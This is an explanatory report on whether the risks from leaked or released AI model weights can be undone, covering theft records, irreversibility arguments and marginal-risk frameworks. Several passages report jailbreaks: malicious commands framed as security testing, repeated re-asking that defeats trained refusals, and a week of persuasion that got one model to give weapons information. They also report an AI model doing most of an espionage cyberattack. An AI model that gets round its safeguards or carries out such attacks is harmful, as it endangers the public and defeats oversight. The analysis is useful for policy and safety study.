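# Whether Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Be Undone After Model Weights Leak

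## Model weights, leaks and three meanings of "irreversible"

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell only the use of the models. If the weights leak, whoever obtains them can keep a copy, alter it and run it without the developer's knowledge, and can use any help the model gives with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Many researchers, companies and governments call that outcome irreversible. People use the word in at least three senses, and whether the claim is right depends a good deal on which one they mean.

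### What weights are

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers the computer multiplies by in those operations. They start out random. During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model acquires its knowledge of chemistry or programming through this process, without anyone writing it in by hand. That knowledge is spread across the weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters. RAND, the American research organisation that in 2024 published a standard study of how to protect weights, defines them as the learnable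 parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

A model's weights are stored as a file or a set of files that can be copied exactly, so even a copy of a copy works as well as the original. Copying leaves the owner's version in place, so no missing file reveals a theft. Copying a leading model costs almost nothing, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars.

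Running the model takes code and hardware as well as the weights file. The code sets out the order of the model's operations. Developers who publish weights usually supply it, but a thief would have to steal or rebuild it. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. To answer at a useful speed, though, a computer has to hold those weights in its processors' fast memory, which takes at least ten specialised chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. Cloud companies rent such chips by the hour. In draft documents that The Decoder quoted in March 2026, Anthropic called its unreleased model Claude Mythos "very expensive for us to serve", but serving paying customers takes far more computing power than running one copy for one purpose.

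A hosted model runs only on servers that its developer controls. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that after launch, the developer can still update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch how people use the model, or shut it down. The developer of an open-weight model, who has published the weights for download, can do none of this to copies that other people hold. A copy of a hosted model's weights also does not include the filters around the model. Training can put refusals into the weights themselves, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training (fine-tuning).

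An incident in July 2026 shows what holding a model's weights makes possible. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of AI models, was investigating a break-in by AI agents from OpenAI. According to CBS News, the guardrails on leading hosted models blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, so none of the attacker's data left its systems. No provider could see or refuse the requests, and the same is true when an attacker runs a leaked copy of a model.

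### How weights get out

In a release, a developer publishes a model's weights on purpose, as Meta has done with its Llama models, the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1, and OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025. A leak is any event that leaves the weights in the hands of people the developer did not choose or can no longer control.

Outsiders can steal weights over a network. They can also do so by getting physical access to the machines, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) points out. An insider authorized to open the file can take it for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a government. Staff could also expose weights by mistake, for example by misconfiguring a system. That is how the Anthropic drafts about Mythos became public, though those files contained no weights.

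Many incidents that news reports call leaks involve only access to a hosted model. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes how an xAI employee left an API key in public code for about two months. The key gave access to at least 60 private models. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an outside group had been using Claude Mythos without permission, apparently through one of Anthropic's suppliers. A developer can end this kind of access by cancelling a key or closing an account, but it cannot revoke a copy of the weights that someone else already holds.

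Distillation is a different problem because it transfers some of a model's ability without taking its weights, by training a new model on the existing one's answers. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The think tank CNAS (2026) warned that distillation bypasses the defences companies have built against weight theft.

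Two leaks of the same file can also have very different results. If somebody posts the weights on a public file-sharing network, everyone with the hardware and the interest gains the ability, including criminals and small groups that want to kill large numbers of people. If an intelligence service steals the weights in secret, one government gains the ability, along with anyone it chooses to supply. That government has reason to keep the weights secret, since publishing them would arm its enemies and reveal the theft to the victim. It probably already had skilled hackers and laboratories, so the model may add less to what it can do.

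If a thief keeps the copy secret, the developer may never learn of the theft. Nobody would then prepare for the consequences, and no court or hosting company could reach the copy. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push established developers towards caution. The copy can also leak again, from the thief.

### The record of theft

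Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model did reach the public in 2023, after the company had given copies to selected researchers, but that was a leak by someone among the recipients and not a break-in.)

The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then came in November 2026, when the American company Fireworks AI disclosed that intruders had gained access to some customers' data. According to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, the data included incomplete model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) describes partially created models, so it is unclear whether the intruders reached fragments of finished models or whole files from unfinished training. Either would be worth less than a working model. The exposed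 weights were probably variants of models that anyone could already download, because Fireworks runs a cloud platform on which developers customise open-source models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). 林 links the break-in to a trade in stolen access to AI models, which suggests that the intruders mainly wanted something to resell.

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading developer's best model. But on 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Reuters, whose version appears in Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, could not verify the report. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the rating means that the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage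 by technically advanced states. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the same story, points out that the *Financial Times* offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had actually taken either company's models. It also reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence in any case. A state that had copied the weights and kept quiet would leave the public record exactly as it is.

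### Uplift and the two capabilities

A model is useful to an attacker only to the extent that it provides uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model. If a group would succeed in 1% of attempts without the model and 3% with it, the uplift is two percentage points. Experts who would have succeeded anyway get almost no uplift from the same model. In its misuse reports, Anthropic (2026) uses the term slightly differently, to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, considering the attack's speed, scale and depth. That definition works for crimes that have already happened, but for a biological attack that nobody has yet carried out with a model's help, analysts have to estimate the change in the chance of success.

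Two capabilities dominate the argument over leaks. The first is help with making and using a biological agent, from choosing and obtaining a pathogen to growing and spreading it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A developer that hosts its model can detect and respond to this kind of misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic would not have seen those conversations if the people had been running a leaked copy of the model themselves.

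The second capability is carrying out a cyberattack with little human direction. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the attackers, though the Chinese embassy disowned them. They got past the tool's safeguards by presenting malicious commands as legitimate security testing. By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and reviewed the model's progress at various points, but the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic shut down the accounts, which it could do because even these capable attackers relied on a service it controlled.

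### Three claims in one word

The plainest meaning of "irreversible" is that nobody can recall the copies, regardless of what people can do with them. Bengio and colleagues use the word this way for the release of open weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think puts a significant barrier in front of casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

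A stronger claim is that nobody can withdraw access to the ability. Zhang comes closer to this claim when he calls open-weight release irreversible because the developer can no longer revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. The two claims are usually true together, but either can be true without the other. If a copy survives on a drive whose owner has no chips to run it, the file cannot be recalled, but the owner cannot use the ability. Conversely, even if every copy of a leaked model vanished, people could still get the ability from any other downloadable model that had it, perhaps one distilled from the first.

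The strongest claim is that the added danger does not fade. Judging it requires comparing the world after the leak with the world at the same date had the leak not happened. The difference in danger can shrink because defences improve and attacks using the model fail. It can also shrink because everybody would by then have had an equally capable model from another source. The second case is much less comforting, because the attacks still succeed even though the leak is no longer the reason.

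Leaked copies of a program can be impossible to recover even after the danger from them has gone. Suppose a program for breaking into computers leaks, and it works through a single flaw in a common operating system. Thousands of people copy it, and nobody can get the copies back. If the manufacturer then repairs the flaw and every machine installs the repair, the copies will still run but will no longer break into anything. Any machine without the repair, such as one in a hospital that has not updated its computers, will still be exposed. A capable AI model is also harder to disarm than this program, because it can search for another flaw when the first one is closed.

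Much of the public dispute over open-weight models is about the strongest claim, that the danger lasts. Both sides could agree that a published file cannot be recalled and still disagree about this. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models. They accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

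There are three main views of what a leak does. The first is that a leak is permanent, and that this should determine how developers and governments treat dangerous models. The second is that a leak matters only for what it adds to the models, tools and information people already have, which analysts call its marginal risk. The third is that a leak speeds up the spread of a capability that was about to spread anyway, so the world loses time to prepare. Which view is most accurate depends on five questions: whether anyone can suppress the copies, whether developers can keep dangerous capabilities out of the weights in the first place, how much a leaked model helps someone carry out a biological attack, how much it helps with an autonomous cyberattack, and whether defences can cancel out that help.

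## The view that a leak is permanent and that permanence should decide

Most people who hold this view developed it for deliberate releases, but it also applies to leaks because a copied file works the same way however its holder got it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early and full statement of the view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, writing that once a developer publishes a model, "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize". A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Testing a model with its safeguards in place is also limited evidence of what a released copy could do, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to do things it never did in the tests.

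Seger and colleagues concluded that some near-future models would be too risky to publish at first, but might become safe to publish later, once society was more resilient and safety methods had improved. In 2023 they judged that existing models were arguably not capable enough to make the most extreme harms possible.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use nearly the same image in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, where they write that open weights come with "no undo button". Nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but they do not take this as a sign of safety, because clear evidence of harm would arrive only after the weights had spread. They argue that developers should publish an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be kept down, which puts the burden of proof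 on the developer.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, has come to use similar terms. In 2025, its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warned that open weights can let harmful abilities spread "rapidly and irreversibly". In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found open-weight models only months behind the best hosted ones and concluded that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

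Amodei also wrote that month, in a post for Anthropic answering the industry letter on open weights, that weights "cannot be withdrawn" once released. He ranks this second among his worries, below the danger that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful models and keeps them for itself. He also opposes a ban on open-weight models, because it would restrict legitimate American businesses but not criminals. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He concedes that the testing would have to be worldwide to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might do so for biological weapons out of self-interest.

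Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and some people have accused it of wanting a ban to protect that business. Amodei opposes a ban, but this only partly answers the accusation, because mandatory tests could also keep some free competitors off the market. However, AISI, which has no model to sell, describes the loss of control in the same way.

None of these writers thinks permanence alone is enough to condemn a release. A published model that can only translate recipes is as hard to recall as one that can design pathogens, but nobody objects to releasing it. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. Permanence matters because nobody can correct a mistake after the weights get out, so someone has to judge the danger beforehand, with whatever evidence exists by then.

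### The controls that go with the weights

AISI names four controls that a developer permanently gives up by publishing a model's weights. After a leak, the developer loses the same four controls over every leaked copy.

| Control | Over a hosted model | Over a copy someone else holds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of misuse in requests and answers. | The developer sees nothing. |
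| Access | The developer can vet customers, reserve the riskiest abilities for a few of them, and ban accounts. | The holder decides who uses the copy. |
| Safeguards | The developer can add a filter, or retrain one, for all users at once. | The holder can run the copy without filters and ignore any correction. |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off. | The copy keeps running. |

When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals trained into its weights by asking again a few times.

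When a model is leaked rather than released, its developer still has all of these controls over its own service. Paying customers still face filters, account checks and refusals, while the people who hold the stolen copy face none of them. Tightening the safeguards after a theft would therefore restrict only the paying customers.

### Two models switched off in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control directive. The directive required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce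 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls were lifted 18 days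 after the models were removed.

A government worried about a model could get it switched off worldwide within hours, and the developer could repair the reported fault before switching it on again. Neither step would have affected a stolen copy. If somebody had taken the weights in the three days after launch, the directive would have cut off the public and the security teams using Mythos 5, while the thief could have kept using the model.

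In a case from September 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, spent a week persuading Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to drop its restrictions. The model then produced dangerous information about bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News reports that Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not received a reply. Even if Moonshot had responded quickly by correcting its own service and publishing a better version, everyone who had already downloaded K2.6 could have kept using it unchanged.

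The June shutdown is better evidence that the control works than that it made anyone safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new launches by the leading developers. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but the government had given it no specific details of the security concern in writing.

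### Catching biological misuse

Monitoring and bans work more slowly and less reliably than a shutdown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the five cases behind the company's bans for possible biological weapons work, all involving working scientists. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm. All five lines of research could also have served medicine or public health.

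In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, planned for a military research institute, aimed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The platform then used other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would have refused, and the virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit the write-ups.

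The controls worked better in a second case. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using false location data and an anonymous email address. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher could use only two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. If the weights of a stronger model had leaked, the researcher could have used that model instead.

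In the other three cases, the filters mostly let the work through. One customer of a reseller used the more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter did not block this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists working on new compounds. The company now thinks it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

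Anthropic's controls did not keep a determined group out for long, but they did let the company learn of research programmes that might otherwise have stayed hidden. In the bird flu case, they also limited the quality of the help the model gave. A leak would remove both benefits, which are valuable, though less so than keeping such groups out altogether.

The same report includes a case that shows the limits of these controls. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the agency's premises with AI models stored there. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended the engineering help, but it could not stop the system.

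### Option value

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why an irreversible choice deserves special treatment, using the development of wild land as their case. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Suppose a government is unsure whether a forest is worth more standing or felled, and expects to know more in ten years. If it preserves the forest now, it can still fell it later, but it cannot undo felling if it learns that the forest was worth more standing. A government that compares only the average benefits of the two choices will therefore fell too many forests, because it ignores the value of being able to act on what it learns, which economists call option value.

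An invented example with two periods shows how this works for a model. The model brings a benefit of 10 in each period people can use it. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it also does harm of 30 if people have it in the first period and 120 if they have it in the second, when attackers' other tools have improved. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is dangerous.

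| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer access that can be withdrawn | 10 − 3 = 7 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 16 |
| Wait, then release if safe | 0 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Release irreversibly now | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 5 |

The 3 and the 12 are the harms multiplied by their 10% chance of occurring. Irreversible release has an expected value of 5, so a developer who asked only whether release does more good than harm would go ahead, even though it is the worst of the three choices. Hosted access is the best choice because the developer gets the benefit in the first period and then ends access if the news is bad.

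In the table, the expected value falls by 11, from 16 to 5, if the hosted model's weights leak at the start. A security measure that cuts the chance of such a leak from 20% to 5% would raise the expected value by 1.65, which is 15% of 11. For comparison, the model's entire benefit in one period is 10.

This analysis assumes that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose it does so only some of the time, and otherwise the developer learns nothing. A developer who has learned nothing should not release in the second period, because the expected harm of 12 exceeds the benefit of 10. Waiting is then worth 9 times the chance of learning, which is more than the 5 from immediate release only if that chance is above 5/9, or about 56%.

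Real developers may not learn that reliably. Anthropic reports that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence for its current models is no longer certain. It also points out that tests can show what a model can do without showing whether anyone would use it that way. The five biological cases came from watching real use. That favours the top row of the table over the middle one, because developers can learn from how people use a hosted model but have only test results for a model locked in a safe.

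### The unilateralist's curse

The second formal argument concerns the number of people who hold the weights. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises in a group where any single member can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose each member wants what is best for the world and estimates, with some error, whether publishing the weights would do good. Any member whose estimate is favourable will publish them. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will badly overestimate the benefit, so a group of careful, well-meaning people can publish a model that nearly all of them correctly think is harmful.

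If ten holders each have a 5% chance of publishing and decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). With fifty holders it is about 92%. If all of them relied on the same tests and always came to the same decision, the chance would stay at 5% however many there were. Real holders probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

The unilateralist's curse is serious here because publishing weights is permanent. A company that launches a hosted model by mistake can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June under orders. But if one of ten holders publishes the weights, the other nine can't prevent the leak by holding back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise people in this position to give weight to the judgement of the others, for instance by following a majority vote. This is sound advice for developers, but a thief who wants to sell the weights, or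 an insider who thinks they belong to humanity, is unlikely to follow it, and every theft adds at least one such person to the group.

The holders may have different models. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A developer that guards its weights well may therefore protect the world only until the least cautious developer with a comparable model releases it.

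### Withholding can be permanent too

In both arguments, holding back is the reversible choice, because a developer can publish a model later but cannot take it back once it is published. Critics answer that holding back also causes permanent harm. If publishing a model would have sped up a treatment, withholding it means that some patients die who could have been saved. And if only a few companies and governments have the best models for long enough, they may gain an advantage that nobody can later take from them.

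Nageswaran presses the second point in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint. He argues that a ban on open-weight models would leave the most advanced AI to a few big laboratories and their governments, who would tell the public that this was for its safety while it also protected their profits. Most users of open-weight models, in his view, are honest, and they find flaws and build protections. The June directive gives some support to his worry about concentrated control. The government removed a service from the public at a few hours' notice without explaining its reasons in detail, and could do so only because the model was on one company's servers. Even AISI counts permanence among the benefits of open weights, because it gives users a dependable base that a provider can't change or discontinue.

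This reply weakens the option value argument without refuting it. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 9 and irreversible release is worth 5, so waiting is still better unless it causes permanent losses of more than 4. If only release caused permanent losses, there would be a presumption in favour of caution. Because waiting can cause them too, the decision requires estimating the losses on both sides.

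Nageswaran makes an exception for biology. He writes that a computer virus can be blocked and patched but a biological virus cannot once it is loose, so the harm from an engineered pandemic could not be undone. Amodei likewise expects attackers in biology to move faster than vaccine makers. Nageswaran's test is whether the harm is permanent, while the option value argument is about whether access is permanent, and either can be true without the other. A leaked model that can only find software flaws gives permanent access, but people can often repair the damage. A hosted model that helped start a pandemic before anybody noticed would do permanent harm, even though its developer could switch it off the next day.

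### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the deaths from open release against its benefits. He considered models able to give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons, a level of ability that Anthropic had just said it could not rule out in its model Claude Opus 4. He estimated that if developers published the weights of such models, around 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if nobody published them and the hosted ones had high-quality safeguards.

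Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt put COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million and thought that open-weight models at this level would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many at least slightly competent people want to cause a pandemic, and on whether a few widely reported attempts would inspire others. A rise of 0.1% gives an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a rise about three times as large or some pandemics worse than COVID-19.

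Greenblatt then valued each death at 1 million to 10 million dollars, a figure meant to cover wider economic damage as well, which puts the cost at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. To offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would as hosted services, and he doubted that they would. On these grounds alone, he judged such releases harmful on balance.

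The larger danger of an AI takeover changed Greenblatt's verdict. He put the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humanity at roughly 30%. He argued that open weights reduce that risk because researchers outside the big companies can study and retrain the models freely, and because the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. He thought this benefit probably outweighed the deaths. Even so, he declined to campaign for such releases, which he described as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He advised people mainly worried about an AI takeover not to campaign against them either. He also said a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate outside body had made the decision.

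The benefit is the weaker part of this calculation. Greenblatt did not try to justify it fully, and said it would shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is typical, publishing the most capable models leads to deaths and adds little to the research.

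Greenblatt also limited his conclusion. He expected open release to become more plainly harmful once models could significantly speed up research into biological weapons, as opposed to helping amateurs with known weapons. He expected it to become bad on balance once models could significantly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that it can no longer rule out meaningful help to sophisticated users in dangerous biological research, which suggests that the first of these thresholds may be close.

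By Greenblatt's own reasoning, a leak looks worse than a release. If an intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them secret, outside researchers learn nothing from them and public awareness doesn't increase. If the thief posts them online, some of these benefits return, but terrorists will use stolen weights while universities and companies may hesitate to. However, his figure of 100,000 deaths is for going from no open models of this kind to some. Once people can download one such model, a leak of another with similar abilities adds fewer deaths, perhaps very few.

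## The view that only the added risk counts

Many researchers and companies think the dispute about open weights should be decided by marginal risk, which is the risk a release or leak adds to existing dangers. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of breaking into a network with the tools they can already get, and a 5.5% chance with a newly published model. The marginal risk is half a percentage point, even if the model can plan the whole attack by itself.

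Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method. The 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open-weight models. They thought many people who warned about these models described what a model could do without checking what people could already do without it. For example, an open-weight model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet.

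"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviews seven earlier studies of misuse, including one by Seger and colleagues, and judges six incomplete. It adds that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger but doesn't show that open models increase it.

### Six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to go through six steps for each threat separately. One of their examples is the automated search for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker in.

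| Step | What the analyst establishes | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws automatically. |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad the problem is without open models | Attackers already have free tools for this. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. |
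| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people | Companies layer their defences, search their own software for flaws and pay outsiders who report them. |
| 4. Added risk | What open models change | The authors knew of no attacker who had succeeded this way. Developers can watch hosted models, but cannot easily tell an attacker's search from a defender's. |
| 5. New defences | How easily people could counter the change | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems. |
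| 6. Assumptions | What the result depends on | Defenders keep getting the best tools and use them, and better models do not tip the balance sharply towards attackers. |

Based on these answers, they judged the marginal risk to be low. But when they applied the same method to faked sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. Users had adapted open image models to depict particular people, which takes much less skill than editing photographs by hand. Many of these models run on a phone, and plausible defences seemed hard to find.

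The answers in the table are nearly three years old, and an analyst today would have to redo them. In the espionage case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hosted model did most of the work of an attack, and AISI has since found that open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. Open-weight models can do far more than in 2024, so an attacker could gain more from one. But attackers can also do more without the next model, which raises the existing risk in step 2 and lowers the risk that model adds.

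### Granting that copies are permanent

Kapoor and colleagues call the release of weights "irreversible" and list the inability to withdraw access among five features that distinguish open models. But every open model has this feature, so it can't explain why they found little added risk in the search for software flaws and a lot in faked sexual images.

This view is sound but incomplete. The permanence of a leak multiplies whatever risk the model adds. If the model adds none, its copies add none either, however long they last, but an extra half a percentage point of risk a year becomes serious over twenty years.

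Because publication is permanent, a developer who underestimates the marginal risk cannot correct the mistake afterward. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework leaves out dangers nobody has yet thought of, which are the ones a developer would most want to be able to correct. They also say that it does not weigh risks against benefits, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to publish.

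Even Anthropic, whose head stresses that leaks are permanent, argued from added risk when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

### The American recommendation of 2024

The US government adopted marginal risk as its standard in July 2024, after President Biden asked for advice on open weights. The advice came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counts only the risks that open models add to those from other technologies, including hosted models. This was partly to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives that are just as risky.

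NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be right. It advised against restrictions "at this time" but told the government to stay ready to act and to track how long open models took to match the abilities of hosted ones.

According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency thought its own standard, marginal risks and benefits, would be "extremely difficult" to measure even with perfect predictions of how well future models would perform. It also warned that evidence for restrictions might appear only after a developer had built or released the dangerous model.

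This is a serious problem for anyone who wants proof of added risk before restricting a release. Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer for the same reason. When the evidence is thin, two assessors who accept the same estimate of marginal risk will decide differently if one requires proof of danger and so approves most releases, while the other requires proof of safety and so refuses most.

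### The July 2026 letter

In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, the signatories also accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, partly because open models bring competition and cheaper AI, and partly because relying on a few hosted models would create single points of failure.

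They also note that closed models "can be breached", so keeping the weights on a server does not guarantee control. But a hosted model with a one in five chance of leaking has a four in five chance of staying under control, while a published model has none.

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard works for harms that begin small, such as fraud, because regulators can see them grow and respond, but it works poorly for an engineered pandemic, which could be a disaster the first time it happens.

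The list of signatories has since grown to more than 200 organisations. Some have an obvious interest, such as Hugging Face and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both earn money from hosted models. Anthropic is not on the list.

### Sanfilippo's ranking of the risks

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, reached a similar conclusion in 2026, although he thinks AI could cause human extinction. In a reply to Amodei, he called open-weight models the "mildest" of the risks.

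He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading AI company, while staff are testing a new model or misjudging how powerful it is. Developers publish open-weight models later, after testing them and after customers have used similar hosted models for some time. He sees leaks, rather than releases, as the real risk. The most powerful closed models will fill only a few terabytes, he writes, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak one.

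His argument depends on open-weight models continuing to trail hosted ones, and on customers' experience with the hosted ones revealing the dangers in time. He also treats access to a hosted model as nearly equivalent to holding a copy, although the hosted model comes with filters, monitoring and bans. Those controls failed in several of Anthropic's biological cases, so they make less difference than they appear to, but they still make some.

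Sanfilippo applies the marginal argument to leaks more consistently than most people do. A developer can compare a model with everything else available before publishing it, but a thief takes the developer's best model, which may have no equal elsewhere and which the developer may not have finished testing.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

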